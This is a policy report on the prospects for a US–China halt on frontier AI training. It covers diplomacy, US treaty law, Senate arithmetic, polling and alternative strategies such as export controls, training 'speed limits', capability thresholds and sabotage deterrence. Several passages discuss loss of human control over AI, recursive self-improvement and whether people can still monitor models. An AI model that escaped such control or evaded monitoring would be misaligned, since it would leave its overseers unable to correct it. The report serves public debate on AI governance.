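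Bessent sees no contradiction between competing with China on AI and agreeing on guardrails. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because their models were the best defence against attacks using Chinese ones, but that keeping a person in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". His position is close to Mark Beall's idea of two races, except that Bessent would cooperate on weapons and still compete to develop superintelligence.

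Domestic events may partly explain Trump's change of tone. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure over technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters in both parties had just shown their opposition to unlimited data centre growth. If that is why his tone changed, it could change back after a few months without such pressure.

### The White House Accord

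The administration's main domestic step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

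Audits could make American companies more careful, and they might give negotiators a tested set of standards to offer Beijing. But the accord is not even a weak international limit. No Chinese company is among the six, and China's government has promised nothing in return. Beijing has no right to see what the auditors find. The announced deadlines do not restrict how capable a model may become. An American company could break its promise without violating any law, and the next president could drop the accord.

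### What does China want?

Xi's call for human control repeated a position from China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and Chinese officials have usually made the two demands together since.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and called for a governance framework with broad consensus. He warned that monopolies and controls would restrict AI to a few countries and companies (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). A year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). These proposals are mainly about who gets access to AI and who writes the rules. They would be hard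 to reconcile with a halt that gave two governments a veto over everyone else's training runs, although Beijing might accept such a halt more readily if it held one of the vetoes.

China regulates its AI companies more heavily than the United States regulates its own. Since August 2023, companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms, and keep the chatbots' output in line with "core socialist values". These rules suggest that Beijing could quickly impose a halt on its companies, but they aren't evidence that it wants one, because they restrict models' public output more than their capabilities.

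No Chinese official appears to have endorsed a halt, a pause or a slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. He wanted AI to advance openly and inclusively. A few days earlier, the Commerce Ministry had responded to American accusations about Chinese AI by accusing the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony" and trying to monopolise computing power, Common Dreams reports. Scientists with official ties, such as Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, have given stronger warnings about the danger, but they were not speaking for the government.

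Supporters of a halt could still use Xi's phrase. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a rule that AI must always stay under human control forbids building one. But a government could also claim that an off switch and a responsible official are enough to meet the rule. Chinese companies have continued to train stronger models since 2023, so Beijing evidently interprets the principle more loosely. However, a US official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks in September reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

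Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls nuclear arms talks among China, the United States and Russia neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. Beijing could make the same objection to an AI halt, because the United States has most of the world's AI chips. During a halt, the United States could use them to run more copies of existing models, and it could resume development faster afterward.

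### Chip controls between the summits

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls with a rule limiting Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that data centres rented abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures.

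It then held back. On 24 November the ministry extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said Beijing was being patient but still had "many options". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, their next obvious chance to define the guardrails. Their trade truce, which they have extended by two months, runs out in January.

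### Is a deal possible?

Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, called an AI deal between Washington and Beijing "next to impossible" in September. He argued that AI is part of each state's core national security interests, so they are very unlikely to cooperate on slowing down. The new chip rule and Trump's insistence on winning both fit his view.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society sees a chance for cooperation because Mythos raised fears in both capitals about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In DigiChina's forum, he suggests crisis channels and joint defensive work, and wants Washington to consider letting China use advanced models to protect its own infrastructure. That would address the Chinese fear Lee describes, of being exposed to tools that only Americans have. But it would also give a rival some access to those tools, which Congress would probably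 resist.

Chang and Triolo disagree less than they seem to. Chang doubts that the two countries will slow down, and most of Triolo's recommendations would let them continue at full speed. The results so far are consistent with both views. Mehta made the most accurate forecast before Xi's visit, predicting a hotline and a promise of further talks.

Talks can also serve purposes other than reaching a deal. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued them for what they could reveal about China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese negotiators presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, which gives each side a reason to say little.

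Chinese commentators are suspicious of American motives too. Asia Times reported that some thought Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared losing the race. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. Bessent's remarks support that reading. An American proposal to halt would therefore be more convincing if the United States gave up something Beijing could see, such as its lead or some of its chip controls.

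Researchers at Fudan University (2026) were more hopeful after the May summit and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Xi also wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. That should help keep the talks going, but it does not require him to accept limits on Chinese AI.

### The United Nations and other countries

The United Nations has set up forums to discuss AI but has not limited it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence without recommending particular policies, and neither body covers military AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's membership, while China voted in favour.

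The Trump administration had already explained its objection in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump did offer that same week to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system.

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Such a treaty would be stricter than the understanding Bessent described, because it would cover individual weapons as well as major operations.

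European governments have concentrated on rights. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defence and sets no limit on training compute. Canada, Japan and the United States helped negotiate it, but China did not. A halt would need China's consent from the start and would have to cover military sites.

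## Could the United States join such a treaty?

If the United States and China agreed on a halt, the president could legally commit the United States to it in three ways. He could make a treaty, for which the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. He could make a congressional-executive agreement, which both chambers of Congress approve by ordinary majorities. Or he could sign an executive agreement alone, relying on powers he already has.

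From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 and at least 259 House seats to their 173, according to Lau and colleagues. The table assumes that every senator votes and every Democrat agrees.

| Route | Votes required | Republican senators needed in 2027 | Past example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 11 | INF Treaty on missiles, 1987 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A House majority, and in practice 60 senators to end debate | 4 | Five-year freeze on missile launchers, 1972 |
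| Executive agreement | None | 0 | Deal that freed American hostages in Iran, 1981 |

### Which route could stop a company?

A treaty alone would probably not stop OpenAI from training a model. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts cannot enforce a treaty as domestic law unless it was meant to take effect by itself or Congress passes a law to carry it out. Even if the treaty was meant to take effect by itself, Congress would have to pass a law to impose prison sentences or spend money. The House would therefore have a say, and the Senate would have to vote twice, once on the treaty and once on the law.

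The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, because it lets foreign inspectors into private factories. The Senate approved it in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law applying it to companies until October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000. A similar delay would ruin an AI halt. The 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress copied that clause, the United States could refuse the challenge inspections that MIRI's draft depends on.

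A congressional-executive agreement would suit a halt better than a treaty, because one act could approve the deal and set the rules for companies. It would also need seven fewer Republican votes in the Senate. But senators guard their treaty power. In 1991, when they approved a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, they declared that they would accept militarily significant arms limits only as treaties.

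An executive agreement is the weakest basis for a halt. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Court upheld the 1981 deal with Iran, which cancelled Americans' lawsuits against that country, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. Congress has accepted nothing similar for AI training. But if it passed the SAFE AI Act, officials would have legal power to limit the growth of AI capabilities, and a president could promise Beijing to use that power.

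Federal arms control law might still prevent the president from joining by executive agreement. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act prohibits any action, under it or any other act, that would oblige the country to limit its "armed forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. A commercial chatbot is not obviously an armament, but a serious halt would also cover the Pentagon's models and data centres, so the president would probably need Congress's approval. A president who disagreed might never have to defend that view in court, since judges often avoid such disputes, but Congress could still refuse to pay for the inspectors.

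The government would have to follow the Constitution however it joined the treaty. MIRI's proposed ban on publishing some AI research would face a free speech challenge even if all 100 senators voted for it.

### How a later president could leave

The Constitution does not mention leaving treaties, and presidents have usually done so without Congress. Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress without deciding whether he had the power to do it alone. Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, though the Senate had approved it by 93 votes to 5. Congress passed a law in 2023 to stop a president from leaving NATO without its consent. It could pass a similar restriction for an AI treaty, but no court has ruled on whether such restrictions are valid.

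A law that carried out the halt would be harder to undo than the treaty. If a new president withdrew from the treaty, training large models would remain illegal for American companies until Congress repealed the law, unless Congress had written it to lapse with the treaty. The president might decline to enforce the law, however, as Trump did in 2025 with the TikTok ban. An executive agreement would give the halt even less protection. Trump left Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 without a vote, and on his first day back in office in 2025 he revoked Joe Biden's executive order requiring developers to report very large training runs.

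### Could a treaty win 11 Republicans?

Three votes on nuclear weapons suggest that it could, though only under favourable conditions.

| Treaty | President | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, May 1988 | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 | All but four of those who voted |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, October 1999 | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 | 4 of 55 |
| New START, December 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | 13 of 42 |

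The treaty would need the votes of 11 of the 44 Republican senators, or a quarter of them. Obama won nearly a third of Republican senators for New START, and the same share would be enough in 2027. Clinton won 7% for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would yield only three votes. Reagan had spent years denouncing the Soviet Union, so few people could accuse him of being soft on it when he negotiated the INF Treaty. Trump's record on China might protect a halt he had negotiated from the same charge.

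Critics of the test ban argued that inspectors could miss small explosions and that the United States might one day need to test its weapons. Both objections would be stronger against an AI treaty, because verification is less mature and the technology is still improving. Obama overcame some of the resistance to New START by promising about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. A president seeking support for an AI halt might have to offer Republicans something comparable, such as heavy spending on defences against AI-driven attacks.

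These treaties also cost private industry very little. The chemical convention could have cost it more, but the Senate still approved it by 74 votes to 26, with 29 Republicans in favour. The American chemical industry openly supported it, partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If the AI companies did the same for a halt, Republican senators would find it easier to vote for one. Nvidia, which sells the chips, would be harder to persuade.

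The 56 Democrats might not all vote for a treaty either. Only 17 senators had signed the September letter asking Trump to consider a mutual pause, and supporters would need another Republican vote for each Democrat who opposed a treaty. Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz have both voiced alarm about AI, but neither has backed a deal with China.

### What if the president will not negotiate?

The Senate can approve a treaty only after a president submits it. Congress can declare that the United States should seek an agreement, and even instruct the State Department to pursue one, as Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley propose. But presidents of both parties have treated such instructions as advice, and Congress has no practical way to make a reluctant president negotiate seriously.

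Congress could prepare for a treaty by funding research on verification, including tamper-proof chips and methods for checking a training run without exposing its code. From January, Democratic committee chairs can also use subpoenas to obtain companies' safety records. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that, shortly before the election, Greg Casar promised that Democrats would bring AI chief executives before Congress if they won the House.

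Congress once went further and halted nuclear tests before any treaty required it. In 1992, a year after Moscow had suspended its own tests, Congress voted for a nine-month moratorium on American tests and strict limits afterwards. President George H. W. Bush objected but signed, because the measure was part of a spending bill that also funded a particle collider in Texas. The test ban treaty opened for signature four years later. The United States kept to the moratorium for decades after the Senate rejected the treaty.

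This is the best historical support for Casar's plan to stop first and negotiate afterwards. But the government ran every nuclear test, so Congress could end them by refusing to fund them. AI companies spend their own money, so Congress would have to pass a ban and rely on the president to enforce it.

Trump could veto such a ban. To override him, Congress would need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. That means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House would have to vote to override, so an override would be harder to win than a treaty vote.

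Members of Congress can improve a measure's chances of becoming law by attaching it to a bill the president needs. Congress overrode only one of Trump's first-term vetoes, that of the annual defence bill. In late 2026, members were trying to add chip export limits to the next defence bill, with support from Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. Lau and colleagues report that one version would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A permanent ban would prevent American negotiators from offering access to those chips in exchange for inspections. Congress could preserve that option by letting the president relax the limits if China agreed to be inspected.

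### What do voters want?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The table shows the four polls from that autumn, along with a Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

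| Poll, dates and sample | Choices | Result | Republicans who wanted less speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue | 44% of Trump voters |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 12% stop, 43% slow, 37% keep, 7% speed up | 41% |
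| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | The same four, but stop or slow only until someone can evaluate safety | 30% stop, 47% slow, 14% keep, 5% speed up | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right or not fast enough | 64% too fast, 27% right, 8% not fast enough | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Too quickly, about right or too slowly | 71% too quickly, 21% right, 1% too slowly | 59% |

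Support for stopping was two and a half times as high in the Quinnipiac poll as in the CBS poll a week earlier. Opinion may have moved a little during the week of Xi's visit, but the wording probably explains most of the gap. CBS asked about AI research and development in general, while Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and gave people a reason to stop and a point at which to resume. Support for stopping until experts have tested a model does not imply support for MIRI's halt, which might last for decades.

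Mentioning a less drastic option also changes how people answer. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters about banning a local data centre. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards. The institute campaigns for such safeguards, so the result supports its position. Even so, the result suggests that support for a ban does not necessarily mean people prefer a ban to regulation.

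### Questions that name China

Voters' answers about China depend on what they have to give up. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, about eight in ten preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). Caution was easy to choose because the question left out the risk that America might lose its lead by being careful.

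In April 2026, Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant falling behind China, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In the Politico poll in September, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over slowing down if that might mean falling behind, according to Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. The results may differ because stricter rules are a milder request than a slowdown.

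Many Americans want both safety and a lead over China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, though 55% in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% called competing with China important, but 81% prioritized safety over staying ahead, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that when AP-NORC asked adults to rate the government's priorities for AI, about eight in ten called human control highly important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

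All these questions omit a treaty's central feature, that China would stop too. People who fear falling behind might accept a joint halt, so the polls may understate support for one, though distrust of Beijing would reduce that support. In a survey from 2024 or earlier by America's New Majority Project, a Republican polling group, 74% of respondents and 66% of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Respondents also became more willing to develop AI as fast as possible after considering the threat of China taking the lead. A useful poll would describe the inspections and then ask about a halt by both countries.

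Voters may also misjudge who would gain from a halt. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 36% of adults thought China was ahead in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. The United States probably still leads, and it has far more chips. Someone who believes China is ahead might think a joint halt would hold China back, or that it would make China's lead permanent.

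### Did the election give Congress a mandate?

AI mattered in the November 2026 election, but mainly through data centres. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their House vote. That was the lowest share for any of the five issues listed, far behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the same question as being about data centres alone. If so, some of the 56% may have been angry about electricity bills rather than worried about superintelligence.

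Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres and related projects, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The article also describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Hashim and colleagues report that less than 0.5% of people in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote. The election gave members of Congress good reason to regulate data centres, but voters did not ask for a treaty.

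Democratic leaders have not even decided who in Congress should handle AI. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee on it. Some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who led the September letter, wanted a joint committee, but Chuck Schumer defeated him for the Democratic leadership on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position on a joint committee.

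The dispute matters because a halt would involve several committees. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee handles treaties, while other committees oversee commerce, chip exports and the armed forces. A single committee could consider the agreement as a whole, though the existing ones would probably still insist on writing the laws. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, led by two Democrats and a Republican, already has more than two dozen members. It can help draft bills but has no formal power to advance them.

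The AI industry funds both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), favours light national rules. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards and chip export controls. Neither group was set up to promote or defeat a treaty with China.

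Before the election, safety groups said that AI would move votes, while industry groups accused them of preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected industry-backed candidates, which should make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. But the companies were then fighting over testing rules and state laws. A treaty that stopped them from training new models would threaten much more of their value, and they could afford to spend far more against it than the seven-figure sum Irreplaceable has put into its campaign for a halt.

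## What do opponents of a halt propose instead?

AI companies' financial interest in opposing a halt does not make their objections wrong. Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that a halt would have most of the drawbacks opponents name. They disagree with opponents mainly about whether anything with fewer drawbacks would work.

### What would a halt cost?

The greatest harm from a halt may be deaths that AI could have prevented. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

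About 60 million people die each year. If stronger AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, each year of a halt would mean 30 million more deaths. The world has a little over 8 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk equals about 80 million expected deaths. By this rough calculation, a one-year halt would have to cut the risk by just under 0.4 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it allowed, and a 20-year halt by 7.5 points. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could justify a halt of about five years at most, even if it removed all of the risk, though someone who also cares about future generations could justify a far longer one.

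The actual harm to medicine should be smaller, because companies could still use existing models and build specialised ones for drug discovery. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that clinical trials, which take years, limit how fast AI can cure diseases. They want to speed up drug testing, which governments could do during a halt.

There is no reliable estimate of what investors would lose from a halt. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion, but that is a company's hope before a share sale. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a six-week training delay, though they were recovering from a slide. Investors can evidently tolerate a six-week delay, but they would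 probably react very differently to a ten-year halt.

The United States would also give up its lead. Amodei's first objection to a pause, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this seems to be an objection to America stopping alone, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. Amodei also values AI's benefits and believes careful developers can build it safely, and these reasons would apply to a joint halt too.

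That belief is the main point of disagreement. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Amodei argues that developers can lower the risk by training, testing and restraining their models well, so the odds are not fixed. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. MIRI thinks that point has already arrived, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would recognise it.

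Inspectors might also learn companies' secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators much the same access as employees have, but Mowshowitz finds that they have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. Companies that hesitate to show their code to American evaluators would resist Chinese inspectors much harder.

Finally, governments would gain new powers over research and computing. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble electricity or the internet. Scher and colleagues reply that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts publication of nuclear research, and that narrow mandates and transparency could limit abuse. Their reply is unlikely to reassure people who already object to that surveillance.

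### Keep the lead and spend it on safety

One alternative is to keep China short of chips and use the American lead to make AI safe. If American companies were two years ahead, they could spend some of that time testing and correcting their models without being overtaken. This approach would not require China's consent. Amodei and OpenAI support three bills that would track exported chips more closely, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to The Business Times.

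But the US lead over China is probably too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The lead appears to be only four to eight months, so a six-week delay would use up between a sixth and a third of it. Export controls would have to widen the lead to well over a year, despite smuggling, distillation and China's own chip factories. Even then, one or two years would have to be enough to learn to control superintelligence.

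American companies also have to worry about each other. Amodei says they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A careful company could lose to a domestic rival long before a Chinese one caught up.

### Regulate at home, or agree on standards with China

A federal law would solve that problem by binding every American company at once. Congress could require tests, licences and audits without waiting for a treaty. Such a law's main opponents fear that the delay it would cause would let China win. In August, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, called one plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also quotes him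 as predicting that large companies would capture the regulator.

Sacks pointed out that drug and aircraft approvals take years. If AI approvals did too, China would overtake the United States, but a test lasting a few weeks would use up only part of the US lead. A harder problem than delay is recognising a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project say regulators cannot yet do so reliably, and warn that companies might continue dangerous work with official approval, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

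An agreement with China on safety standards would extend such rules to the other main competitor without limiting AI capabilities. Amodei's September plan would keep export controls but coordinate with China as far as verification allows. Both governments could gain from fewer accidents, and neither would have to give up its place in the race. But Beijing would have to enforce the standards on companies that Americans could not easily inspect. And if nobody has solved alignment, both countries could follow the standards fully and still build something they cannot control.

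### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's essay of 30 November contains the most detailed proposal for slowing AI without stopping it. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor. A regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

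He wants four other rules alongside the speed limit:

- risk assessments before companies train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release
- tests and audits by the government or approved outsiders, with power to block dangerous models
- independent evaluators inside the companies
- safety standards that rise with a model's capability, with power to stop training if a company falls short.

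States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is much weaker than a halt, and the company can still use the new model for safety and security research during those 14 days. Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports.

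The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving at 50 km/h instead of 90 near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading the sequel, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. If there are that many generations, the legal version's waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

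The real delay would be shorter, because older models and human researchers could keep working during each wait. A 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, but neither would limit how much each generation could improve on the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Greg Casar responded by promoting his bill to ban superintelligence.

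Others questioned whether Anthropic would support its own plan in Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of the essay but pointed out that the company had backed only one federal bill, an October draft that would not let the government block models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Karpf had objected in September that the AI industry should not police itself and that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei now wants binding laws, which partly answers Karpf, but Bullock's criticism will still apply until Anthropic lobbies for a strong bill.

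The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capability thresholds, a different kind of limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and want the first test to be whether people can still monitor the model. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work.

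Perplexity is easier to measure than a model's ability to overthrow a government, but it mainly reflects what the model learns in pre-training. Post-training could therefore make a model much more dangerous without moving it past a perplexity threshold. Altman and Brockman would also use other evaluations, but regulators would then face the usual arguments about which tests matter.

Either limit could work without China only while the United States stayed far enough ahead. Amodei thinks the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions, and that export controls can preserve that advantage. He also has to assume that researchers will learn how to control stronger models from the problems in today's. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

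### Deter dangerous projects with sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government might begin with spying and cyberattacks, then bomb data centres if those failed.

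Enemies could threaten to disable each other's dangerous AI projects without trusting each other or signing anything, which is the attraction of this approach. But Washington and Beijing would each have to notice a dangerous project in time, be able to disable it, and accept that their own projects were equally vulnerable. Each would also have to interpret an attack on a data centre as a limited warning rather than the start of a war. The threat could work even if nobody knew how to control AI, provided both sides stopped before they lost control.

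MIRI's treaty also allows sabotage and air strikes as a last resort. With its compute limits, governments would at least know in advance what might provoke an attack. Without agreed limits, China might attack a project that Americans considered routine, or wait until it was too late.

### Build it together

A single international project could end the AI race by leaving no competitors. Its members could slow down whenever they found a problem, and share the medicines and wealth the project produced. The United States and China would have to trust each other with part of the control. The project's scientists would still have to solve alignment, but without a rival to hurry them.

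The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. China might object in the same way if American companies kept their best models while the project was being organised.

A joint project would also need most of the monitoring and enforcement that a halt would, since its members would have to track chips and stop everyone else from building a rival. MIRI accepts a closely monitored global project as a possible way to end a halt. The two plans differ mainly on whether scientists must solve alignment before the project builds stronger models or may try to solve it while building them.

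### Strengthen society's defences

Kapoor and colleagues want to make society more resilient to harm from AI. Aligning models is one of many defences in their plan, and they consider resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so hospitals, banks and water systems will need protection whatever the leading laboratories do. Better defences would help against a Chinese or American model, or a criminal with a downloaded copy, and governments could start building them without Beijing's agreement.

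This strategy depends on danger growing slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to be limited by how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. But Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it helps build its successors. Both could be right, since an agent that cannot write a good paper may still speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments.

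Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than defence. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers could strike first. For example, AI might learn to break into power grids before engineers had used it to secure them. Better firewalls or vaccine factories would also offer little protection against a superintelligence that could invent new kinds of attack.

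The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* acknowledges that governments have also been reluctant to invest in resilience. This is a practical problem for a strategy meant to avoid extraordinary powers, because officials may resort to emergency measures after the first disaster if ordinary ones remain unfunded.

### Which strategies leave room for a later halt?

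| Strategy | What would help a later halt | What would get in the way | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead through export controls | Better records of where chips are | More Chinese chip factories; less trust; controls that negotiators cannot trade away | Probably harder |
| Regulate at home | Legal power to stop American companies; experienced inspectors | Official approval could make stronger models look safe | Compatible |
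| Agree with China on standards | Regular contact and tested inspection methods | Governments might settle for standards alone | Compatible |
| Slow down | More time to negotiate; a limit that governments can tighten | Models keep improving in the meantime | Compatible if talks move quickly |
| Threaten sabotage | Better intelligence about foreign projects | A reason to hide data centres and keep inspectors out | Harder |
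| Build AI in one joint project | Shared chip controls and a ban on rival projects | The project itself advances the frontier | Compatible at first |
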